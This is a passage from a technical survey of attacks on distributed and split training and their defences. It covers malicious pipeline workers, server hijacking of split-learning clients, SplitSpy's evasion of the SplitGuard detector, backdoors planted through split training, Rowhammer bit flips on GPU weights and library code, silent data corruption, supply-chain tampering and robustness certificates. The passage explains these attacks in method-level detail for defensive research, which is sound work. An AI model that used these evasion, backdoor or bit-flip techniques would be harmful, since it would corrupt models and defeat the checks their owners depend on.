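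The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was split into 22 stages, with 176 workers in total. At each vulnerable stage, three of the eight workers were malicious. A fifth of the attackers acted at a time, all tampering with activations. SENTINEL banned 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Judging by the batch size and number of steps, the model saw only about 500 million tokens, so the result covers the beginning of a normal training run. In a longer test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 steps. Half of the workers at each vulnerable stage were malicious, but only one attacked at a time, and the model ended within 0.01 of its normal loss on all three text collections.

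The settings did not always suit other models. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 64 workers, SENTINEL banned every worker that sent delayed activations, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. Attackers made up 37.5% of the workers at each stage, so banning everyone would have been equally precise. On the same model, the verifiers missed every worker that added noise to gradients, and the noise raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.81.

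The most realistic test ran on 128 separate cloud machines using SWARM, a system that sends each batch to whichever worker is free at the next stage. Training failed under attack without verification but continued normally with it, even though SENTINEL banned only two-thirds of the attackers. An undetected attacker contaminates one pipeline in a fixed grid, but SWARM's random routing can carry its messages to any worker at the next stage. Those messages can distort every verifier's averages and make honest workers look suspicious.

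### What SENTINEL takes for granted

Honest participants must run the first stage and the last two. These stages handle the training text and compute the loss, so whoever controls them can corrupt the data or the labels directly, while the messages between stages would look normal.

The verifiers must also be honest, and all traffic has to pass through them. They are affordable to run because they need no graphics card. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate about $0.15 an hour for a verifier and $1.21 for a worker. In SWARM, the machines that route the data can also do the checking. A project that wanted volunteers to run the verifiers too would need another way to establish trust.

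The verifiers need about 1,000 honest training steps to establish what is normal before outsiders join, so the model's owner must own enough machines for at least one complete pipeline. For a 40-stage model with eight workers per stage, that means 40 trusted machines out of 320. The owner needs these machines anyway because volunteers may leave at any time.

An honest majority at every stage is the hardest condition to guarantee. The researchers placed exactly two or three attackers among the eight workers at a stage, but a real project can't spread attackers evenly because it can't identify them. If each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, a stage of eight has an 11% chance of containing four or more attackers. With 13 stages, the chance that at least one lacks an honest majority is 79%.

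The paper gives a formula for the number of malicious workers that random assignment can tolerate:

b ≤ dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/q)),

where p is the number of stages, d the number of workers per stage and q the acceptable risk of failure. For 16 stages, eight workers and a 5% risk, the right-hand side is about −13, so the formula guarantees nothing for the grid in the main experiment. Larger stages solve the problem. With 64 workers at each of the 13 stages and the same 25% chance, the risk is below 1%.

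SENTINEL also doesn't check the averaging of parameter gradients among workers at the same stage, where a worker can still send false values. Dolatabadi and colleagues added Krum at that step and, in a separate run, the related rule Bulyan. The loss rose slightly, from 3.84 in normal training to 3.87 and 3.88. This shows that the defences can work together, but it doesn't show that the combination stops an attacker who targets both steps.

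### A server that redirects its client's training

In split learning, a client such as a hospital keeps its private data and trains the first layers of a network, while a server trains the rest. The client sends only activations, and the server returns the gradient for them. The client does far less computation than it would to train the whole model. In a variant called U-shaped split learning, the client also keeps the last layers and the labels.

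The client has to trust that the returned gradient serves the agreed task. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, showed that a dishonest server can use it to teach the client's layers something else. Their feature-space hijacking attack doesn't try to ruin the model but to recover the private data. The server needs a public dataset of the same general kind, such as other photographs of faces, but doesn't need to know the design of the client's network. The attack works as follows:

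1. The server trains an encoder and a decoder on the public data, so that the decoder can rebuild an image from the encoder's output.
2. It trains a third network, the discriminator D, to give high scores to the encoder's outputs and low scores to the client's activations.
3. It sends the client the gradient of log(1 − D(f(x))), where f is the client's network and x the private data. Following this gradient makes the client's activations look more like the encoder's outputs.
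4. Once the two are hard to tell apart, the server feeds the client's activations to its decoder and obtains approximate copies of the private images.

The client updates its parameters exactly as the protocol requires. Keeping the labels private doesn't help, because the server can ignore the gradient from the client's last layers. In a longer chain, any dishonest party can send malicious gradients to those before it, so decentralised pipelines face a similar risk. SENTINEL's tests covered only attempts to disrupt training.

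Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed recognisable handwritten digits within about 1,000 training steps and faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly affected the final quality. The public data didn't have to match the private data closely. Attacks on CelebA still worked when the server used a more varied collection of faces, and the server could reconstruct digits that were missing from its own data. The server could also infer a single attribute by training a classifier in place of the decoder, and it identified the recorded gender of people in the photographs with over 90% accuracy.

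One earlier privacy defence trains the client's layers to make their activations less correlated with the raw data. It didn't stop this attack, because the server still controlled what the layers learned. Differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients to limit how much any one record can affect the result, only delayed the attack.

### Detecting a hijacked client

A client in federated learning has the whole model and can measure its accuracy, but in split learning the server could train a separate, honest model and use it to pass an accuracy test. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) therefore looks for signs of hijacking in the gradients. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. If the server is training the agreed task, the wrong labels produce gradients with an unusual direction and size. A hijacking server's loss doesn't depend on the labels, so its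 gradients look the same as usual.

The client collects the gradients from fake batches in a set F and those from regular batches in a set R, and divides R at random into R₁ and R₂. For any two sets, θ is the angle between the sums of their gradients, and d is the difference between their average lengths. The client then computes

S = (θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)) / (d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)),

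with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose the fake and regular gradients differ by an angle of 1.5 radians and a length of 4, while the two regular sets differ by 0.3 and 0.5. Then S is 1.3, which suggests an honest server. If both comparisons give the same angle and length difference, S is 0, which suggests an attack. The client discards the updates from fake batches, so the random labels don't harm its layers.

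Erdoğan and colleagues found, on four datasets of small images, that the difference became clear before a hijacking server could extract useful information, which gives the client time to stop training. Noise from differential privacy could give the client longer to notice.

Fake batches are useful because a model trained on the real task makes large errors on random labels, but the server can use those same errors to detect the fakes. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitSpy, an attack in which the server secretly trains such a model. The server treats the examples with the largest errors as probable fakes and returns honest gradients for them, but returns hijacking gradients for the rest. It therefore appears honest in SplitGuard's comparison.

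Two later detectors do not use fake labels. Gradients Scrutinizer, proposed together with SplitSpy, examines statistical properties of the gradients that an honest task normally produces. SplitOut uses the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a value is compared with its nearest neighbours, and stops training when the server's gradients look like outliers. Attackers have adapted with SIA, in which the server trains the client on the real task and the hijacking goal together to make the gradients less conspicuous.

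The survey marks the attacks and defences that were designed for or tested on large language models, and none of these hijacking methods or detectors has that mark. Results on small images may be a poor guide to language models. When a language model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a server that recovers the labels also recovers the private text.

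A detector that looks for false gradients also can't catch a server that sends correct ones. Liu and colleagues describe several attacks in which the server follows the protocol and reconstructs the data from the activations alone, for example by training an imitation of the client's network. Preventing these attacks requires changing or encrypting what the client sends. They consider full encryption currently too slow for fine-tuning language models.

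### Backdoors planted through split training

A client can tamper with the messages as well. In the Smash Poisoning attack, malicious clients use past gradients to change their activations in the direction that increases the loss. Clients can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give an answer they chose. The SafeSplit defence checks the server's parameters for abrupt changes after each client's turn and restores an earlier version if it finds one.

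Planting a backdoor is harder for a server because it can't put a trigger into the client's raw data. Tajalli and colleagues, who first studied this problem, tried two methods, one using a substitute client and the other using a network that inserts the trigger into the activations. Both worked on simple datasets but largely failed on more complex ones.

Later attacks were more successful. If the server has the labels, it can use a method called IBAS to train an imitation of the client's network on public data and produce activations that contain the trigger. The server substitutes these for some of the real activations, changes the labels to match and returns the resulting gradients, which teach the client's layers to respond to the trigger. Another method, SFI, implants the backdoor only after learning to imitate the client. Liu and colleagues describe this approach as more stable and accurate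 in complex settings. Dullahan fine-tunes only the server's own layers after joint training has finished, so a client cannot detect the attack by monitoring gradients during training.

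## Corrupted parameters and library code inside a component

Changing a single bit in a component's stored parameters or code can cause a lasting fault, because one bit can greatly alter the value of a stored number.

### How one bit changes a weight

Many networks store each weight in 16 bits. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e, and ten hold a fraction m. The number is normally

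±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

A weight of 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so e is 8, or 01000 in binary. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11000, or 24. The weight becomes 1.28 × 2⁹, or about 655, which is 65,536 times its original value. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight by less than 0.00001.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0, multiplies a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. Another common format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one can multiply a number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In both formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number with a magnitude below 2. Most weights are far smaller than that, so flipping that bit nearly always enlarges them.

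### Ranking bits by their gradients

An attacker who can flip only a few bits needs to know which ones do the most damage. A bit-flip attack from 2019 used gradients to choose them. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) describes the attack as ranking bits by their estimated effect on the loss. If the loss has derivative g with respect to a weight, a flip that changes the weight by Δ changes the loss by about gΔ.

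Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes its value by 128 steps, and flipping the others changes it by 64, 32 and so on down to 1. Suppose the loss has a derivative of 0.05 per step for one weight and 0.002 for another. Flipping the 32-step bit of the first weight changes the loss by about 1.6, while flipping the top bit of the second changes it by about 0.26. The attacker must also choose bits that move the weight in the harmful direction when flipped. These estimates are rough for large changes, so it makes sense to run the program on the best candidates before choosing.

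Floating-point weights make this ranking less important, since the top exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight may do enough damage.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips. When a program accesses some rows of memory cells very rapidly, neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip, even if the program has no permission to write there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated this on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, with eight bit flips across four memory banks. In their setup, the attacker shares the card with the victim, and the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to detect and repair errors, is off.

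In tests of five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights, a bit flip in the top exponent bit of a weight reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% or less, and the others' accuracy to 0.12% or less. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight. Even so, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the models' accuracy on average, without using gradients. The attack was less successful on 32-bit weights because none of the known flips fell on the top exponent bit.

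A later attack from the same university changed library code instead of weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to gain write access to other programs' memory on an A6000, again with ECC off. It then disabled one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices for PyTorch. The accuracy of the same five classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%. Disabling randomly chosen branches had no comparable effect in 1,000 attempts. A systematic search through 5,436 branches took less than two hours and used only one of the models.

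A check of the weights would miss this attack because the weights are intact. But anyone who regularly tests the system on a few labelled images would easily notice that its accuracy is no better than guessing, even though the researchers call the attack stealthy. Code that spoiled only a small share of answers would be harder to catch.

NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main protection. It slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and uses about 6% of memory, and two cloud providers left it off by default on such cards. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC isn't sufficient. With ECC off, their improved method produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models, including about 114,000 on the A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack.

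When flips are this frequent, two or three sometimes land in the same 16-byte block, where ECC can repair only one. With ECC on, tests of four banks of an A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, about one an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. In one other case, the hardware misidentified three wrong bits as a single error, changed a fourth bit, and reported a successful repair.

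The team used these errors to take control of the host computer, not to damage a model, but the same false repair could corrupt a model weight. They found no flips on the newer cards they tested or on those with HBM, the type of memory common in data centres, so the evidence mainly concerns one generation of workstation cards.

### Silent errors in training

Even without an attacker, a defective chip can also return a wrong result with no error message, which is called silent data corruption. Google estimated that this affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it.

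Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained the same language model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They used software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference was an error. In one test, 12 of the 15 machines produced wrong values inside the network's layers. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values from the forward pass through attention were wrong. On ten of the twelve, the error rate was below 2 in 10,000 for every type of calculation, though single values could be wrong by a factor of over 100.

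Most of this error disappeared before it reached the parameter updates. When the researchers reset both copies to the same weights after each step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length, and on 12 machines it stayed below 2%. Without the resets, the pretraining loss remained similar, but the weights drifted away from the healthy copy's. Drift alone is weak evidence of harm, because even a tiny difference can grow over many training steps without making the model worse. Fine-tuning on most faulty machines also gave normal results, but on some the loss spiked, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

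The effect of a bit flip on training depends on which bit flips. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a 60-million-parameter model in one of every ten steps, far more often than real chips fail. Flips in the sign, the fraction and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips that can multiply a value by 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flips that can multiply a value by four billion or more produced NaN.

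Nearly all the measurable increases in loss came from faults in the backward pass. The length of the gradient, normally about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some of these runs. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes.

Xia and colleagues' explanation is that gradients are often very small, and small numbers have more zeros among their exponent bits, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. In bfloat16, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, the exponent bits become 01111010, and the same flip divides it by 65,536. The program can undo the scaling by dividing by 2¹⁵ before it updates the weights.

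### Spikes that fade and errors that last

The size of a loss spike predicts lasting damage poorly. Xia and colleagues injected faults into the parts of two small transformers. Attention in these models compares "queries" with "keys" to decide how much of each word's "value" to use. Errors in the values caused large spikes that later training mostly removed, whereas errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end.

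The cause is softmax, which turns the comparisons into shares between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1 however large the error is, so nothing downstream looks unusually large. The network attends to the wrong words and learns from the result.

This seems to conflict with the finding that faults in the forward pass are mostly harmless, but Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time. They also judged lasting damage by comparing changes in the final loss with the differences between fault-free runs, which were below 0.0005, so even a very small change counted.

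Their defence treats the two passes differently. It computes queries and keys twice and compares the results, and it watches for unusual growth in activations by comparing machines that hold the same weights. For the backward pass, it scales the gradients as described above. If a check in the forward pass finds a fault, the program repeats the step. The table shows how much 813 injected faults raised the final loss of a model with one billion parameters:

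| Protection | Slowdown | 10 wrong values per fault | 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0172 | training failed |
| Check for infinite values and NaN | about 0% | 0.0172 | 0.118 |
| ATTNChecker, which checks attention | 7.65% | 0.0175 | 0.107 |
| Detector of harmful updates | 12.1% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |

The harmful-update detector, which follows the method of Altenbernd and colleagues, did better against the larger faults, presumably because they are easier to detect. In a separate test, TrainSDC's own activation monitoring caught only 17 of 48 small faults, and 7 of 48 on a second model. For small faults, gradient scaling alone reduced the extra loss to 0.0003, so most of the missed faults probably did little harm.

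The method relies on faults not recurring, and in the tests the researchers switched the faults off for the repeated step. A defective chip that makes the same mistake twice would pass the comparison of queries and keys. Such checks also don't address deliberate tampering, because an attacker can choose wrong values of ordinary size. Dishonest training workers can do this by reversing the signs of gradients.

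### Harmless-looking code in a library

An attacker can also corrupt a component by contributing code to a library it uses. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, point out that all the packages in a Python program share memory and that any of them can replace the others' functions and variables. The widely used package `transformers` depends, directly or indirectly, on 305 others. Security tools usually look for stolen files, suspicious system calls or strange network traffic, but an attack on a model's robustness needs none of these.

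One of their examples changes how a program shrinks images. A safe method averages all the pixels in each block, while a simpler one keeps a single pixel per block. If a program uses the simpler method to shrink an image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100, an attacker who alters the 1% of pixels it keeps controls everything the model receives. Averaging would reduce each altered pixel's influence a hundredfold. A compromised package can substitute the simpler method even when the program's own code specifies the safe one.

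Another attack makes the model's scores appear more confident without changing its answers. This stops a defence from detecting suspicious queries near the boundary between two classes. The researchers illustrated these attacks with short pieces of code and did not measure how much robustness a real service would lose.

They also studied how much developers discuss such risks. They collected 549,635 bug reports and proposed code changes from 50 popular deep-learning projects, and used two language models to find those related to supply-chain security. In a sample that two researchers checked by hand, the method found 97.8% of the relevant items, and 78.9% of the items it flagged were relevant. The flagged share was 1.4% for PyTorch, 1.8% for TensorFlow and 3.1% for the transformers library. Flagged shares varied over a similar range across 50 popular Linux-related projects.

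Most of the discussions were about measures such as pinning the version of a dependency, usually to keep results reproducible. Only six projects had at least ten discussions about isolating code. These shares are an indirect measure of security, since a large project also receives many reports about other matters.

Gao and colleagues recommend scanning all dependencies for code that overwrites parts of other packages. A check inside the running program is unreliable because the malicious package can overwrite the check as well.

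### Wrong derivatives

A fault in the code for the backward pass can leave every output correct, so tests that check only outputs don't reveal it. If the derivative of u² comes out as u instead of 2u, every gradient that passes through that step is half its correct size. This slows training, but it doesn't change an FGSM attack whose gradient passes entirely through that step, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. If the code leaves out one of several gradient paths, the signs can change too. Kassis and colleagues found incomplete gradients with this kind of effect in tests of diffusion purification, where the errors made weak defences look strong.

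Engineers can catch many such mistakes by comparing the derivatives of single operations with estimates from slightly changed inputs.

### Protecting stored parameters

The simplest protection for a stored model is a cryptographic checksum, a short number computed from the file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the checksum, so a program with a trusted copy of the checksum can reject an altered model. But a checksum can't repair the damage, and a check at loading time misses bits that flip later.

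Limiting activations can contain some of the later damage. If a weight of 0.01 becomes 655 and multiplies an activation of 1, a limit of 10 reduces the result from 655 to 10. Altenbernd and colleagues cite an earlier method that monitors activations and clips unusual ones. Such limits don't catch wrong values of normal size, such as attention shares assigned to the wrong words.

Duan and colleagues designed PARDEF to defend against several kinds of tampering without retraining the model. It shuffles and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, which leaves the outputs unchanged but makes sensitive weights harder to locate. It stores the weights as 8-bit numbers in an error-correcting code, which the program checks when it loads them. When the model runs, PARDEF averages the outputs of several runs, each with slightly different random noise in the weights, and uses more runs for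 uncertain inputs.

The table shows the share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that an attack made a ResNet32 classifier get wrong. The attackers in the last two columns knew how the defence worked but not its key:

| What the attacker changes | No defence | PARDEF, adaptive attack | PARDEF, attack adapted to several parts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few bits | 82.3% | 40.1% | 48.1% |
| Whole channels | 93.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
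| Many weights slightly | 20.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |

PARDEF weakened the attacks, but they still did considerable damage. It barely helped one network on CIFAR-100 against small changes to many weights. The network misclassified 24.4% of images with PARDEF and 25.7% without it. PARDEF also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points on ResNet32 and VGG16 and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on two vision transformers. A typical answer took up to 7% longer, but an attacker could slow the model about fourfold by making every input look uncertain.

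Aegis, a defence specifically against bit flips, stopped them slightly better, but it lowered accuracy by 4.7 to 17.2 points in the same tests. For the case in which Duan and colleagues measured the 17.2-point loss, its designers had reported a loss of 1.26 points.

The error-correcting code repaired 64–70% of the blocks damaged by 50 bit flips and detected nearly all the rest, with at most 0.6% silently wrong. The program is designed not to load a model with damage it can't repair. A model with many damaged blocks would almost certainly be blocked, so the table's error rates for bit flips apparently come from models that loaded anyway. Blocking a damaged model prevents wrong answers, but it also lets an attacker take the model out of service.

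PARDEF's strongest guarantees depend on protected hardware that keeps the key secret. It is also not designed to address tampering after the model has loaded, which is when Rowhammer changes weights in GPU memory.

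## Proving limits on how far an error can spread

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one input, no change within a stated budget alters the program's answer. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a different change within the budget might still succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier's certificate as a radius around an input within which every other input gets the same label.

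Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly, with a proof that no change within a chosen radius alters the prediction. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If these are 60% and 75% at the same radius, then for 15% of the inputs, nobody has found a change that causes an error or proved that none exists.

### From a margin to a radius

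The margin M is the gap between a classifier's two highest class scores. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) turned this margin into a certificate. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, a change δ in the input moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2 times the length of the move. The label therefore can't change if

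‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 L).

Suppose the scores are 2.9, 1.5 and 0.4, and L is 2. The margin is 1.4, so the certified radius is 1.4/2.83, or about 0.49. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can shrink the margin by at most 0.85, which leaves the top class at least 0.55 ahead.

Once L is known, the certificate needs only one run of the network. But a large margin guarantees little if L is also large. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but a change of length 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

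### A tighter bound than the product

The product of the layers' constants can be a loose upper limit on L because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the next layer multiplies by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but L is 1 because the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling.

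In an ordinary trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues' layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so the resulting radii may have been up to 40 times too small.

LipSDP, an earlier method, gets a tighter bound by solving one large matrix problem that covers all the layers. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of both the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split the problem into a series of small ones. Their method carries a matrix M from layer to layer, which records how far the network has stretched each direction so far:

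M₀ = I, Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ.

Here Wᵢ holds the layer's weights, and Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers that the method chooses to keep the final bound small. If W is the last layer's weight matrix and M the matrix that reaches it, the bound is

L = √σ_max(WᵀWM⁻¹).

The full method, ECLipsE, sets a separate number for each neuron by solving a small optimisation problem at each layer. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one number per layer, computed from a formula. In the two-layer example, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 70.7. ECLipsE can use Λ₁ = diag(0.02, 200), which makes M₁ = diag(0.01, 100) and gives the exact answer, 1.

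Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast mainly on networks with random weights. With 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, the two versions of LipSDP failed at 30 and 50 layers. ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than the comparable version of LipSDP and took 15.63 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. ECLipsE took more than 30 minutes once layers reached 300 neurons. Both ECLipsE methods gave bounds very close to those of their LipSDP counterparts and below the product bound. On four trained three-layer digit classifiers, all the methods gave similar bounds.

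### Networks designed for certification

Designers can avoid most of the looseness by using only layers with a constant of 1, such as orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Training then has to produce large margins as well as correct labels. For a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, such a network needs a margin of at least 0.2.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replace convolutions with simple shifts between neighbouring pixels. Their largest model has two billion parameters. The table shows their best results with the radius measured in the 2-norm:

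| Images | Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A change of length 36/255 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.65 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who is allowed to move every value by 8 can make a change about 12 times as long.

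The approach also excludes components such as attention layers, which most language models use. These layers multiply the input by functions of itself, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Errors in the certifier

Software based on a correct theorem can still have bugs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug that made an existing certifier underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which barely affects the network's behaviour. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Within that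 radius, the researchers found damaging changes for 8,682 of the digits it had certified, out of 10,000 in the test.

They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions, but the network it certifies still rounds its numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this kind of gap with networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the study.

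### Certificates for a pipeline

A certificate for one network doesn't cover the stages after it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) gives a rule for combining certificates in software built around a large language model. The certificates cover the calculations that use the model's output, such as ranking documents or checking a proposed action, but the model itself remains unverified.

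Each stage has a gain gᵢ, which limits how much it can magnify an incoming difference. It also has a margin mᵢ. For incoming differences below the margin, the gain holds and the stage's decision stays the same. If the input changes by less than ε₀, the limits on the differences reaching the stages are

ε₁ = ε₀, εᵢ₊₁ = gᵢεᵢ,

and the final result is unchanged if εᵢ < mᵢ at every stage. This is the earlier error recursion without new errors along the way. The largest budget that the rule can guarantee is

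B = minᵢ mᵢ / (g₁g₂ … gᵢ₋₁).

Suppose three stages have gains of 2, 3 and 0.5 and margins of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. Dividing each margin by the product of the gains before it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the budget is the smallest of these, 0.2. The last stage sets the limit, even though it tolerates the largest error, because the first two stages can magnify an error sixfold. The rule also requires every gain to be finite. A solver layer meets this condition only if its smallest singular value stays bounded away from zero.

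A stage that makes a discrete decision has a gain of zero within its margin, because a change that small leaves its output unchanged. Koomullil illustrates this with seven stages whose gains are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The budget is 0.12, which is the first stage's margin. The fourth stage's margin is only 0.08, but this doesn't lower the budget because the second stage has already stopped the error. The budget covers only changes to the original input, so a fault that enters just before the fourth stage has to stay below 0.08.

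Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the rule for two stages. Koomullil proves the general rule in the text by repeating the two-stage argument, but Lean has not yet checked that proof.

### What the proofs assume about text encoders

A text encoder turns a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can compare texts by calculation. The certificate for this step records the largest distance that any rewording of a query, from a finite list, moves the encoder's output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, none of these rewordings can change the query's computed similarity to any document by more than that distance.

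The gain of 1 therefore applies to the comparison of encoded texts, not to the encoder. Without a separate Lipschitz bound for the encoder, there is no proven limit on how far a rewording outside the list could move the output. The certificate also assumes that the listed rewordings keep the meaning.

Koomullil also uses the largest distance in the list as the encoder stage's margin. This seems backwards, because an encoder that reacts more strongly to rewording gets a larger margin. The tolerance should depend on how far the documents' similarity scores are from the point where the search results would change.

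In a test with 209 short questions, rewording a question changed the set of ten best search results in 81–85% of cases, depending on the encoder. The certified bound on similarity couldn't distinguish these cases from the others, because both kinds fell within it. The bound can be correct and still too loose to show that the results will stay the same.

### Verifying two networks and a set of rules

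Some verifiers analyse a neural network and a reasoning component as one program. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, did this for two networks that receive the same dashboard-camera image. One network estimates whether there is a red light (r) or a car in front (c), and the other whether to brake (b) or accelerate (a). The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the decisions obey the rules is

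p = b + (1 − c)(1 − r)a.

The verifier uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each value with a range and calculates the range of every later value. Suppose the allowed changes to the image keep b between 0.6 and 0.9, a between 0.1 and 0.4, r between 0.7 and 0.8, and c between 0.1 and 0.2. The lower limit on p is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.616. Since this exceeds 0.5, the verifier certifies the image. The true minimum is 0.664, because a and b add up to 1 and can't both be at their lowest. Ignoring such connections makes the method fast, but can make its limits looser than necessary.

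The experiment used 3,143 frames from real driving videos, a fifth of them for testing. The table gives the share of test images that the verifier certified, with the budget in the maximum norm:

| Budget | Certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each image took about 0.09 seconds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest budget is only about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. The ranges may have become too wide, so the 0% doesn't mean that damaging changes exist for every image. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks for verification would allow much larger budgets.

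A certificate of consistency also doesn't prove that the car will stop at a red light. If a change hides the light from one network and makes the other accelerate, their decisions are consistent, so the rules still hold.

In a separate test, a network read handwritten digits and a reasoning component added them. With five digits and a budget of 0.001, the fast method certified 76.67% of the sums. A slower method that calculated exact limits for the addition certified 78.31%. With a budget of 0.01, the slower method couldn't finish a single sum of five digits in 72 hours.

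### The dispute over security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, but it doesn't show that the current label is right, so an attacked image can receive a certificate for the wrong label. They also point out that attackers can use certified radii to work out which nearby changes are not worth trying. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater".

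A certified radius is the distance within which a change to the input provably cannot change the model's label. Suppose attackers can move an input by at most 0.3, and an input arrives with a certified radius of 0.5. The original input lies within 0.3 of the one that arrived, so it must have the same label. The certificate therefore proves that tampering within the attackers' limit did not change the label, though it doesn't show whether any tampering occurred. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled inputs, so it also accounts for the model's ordinary mistakes.

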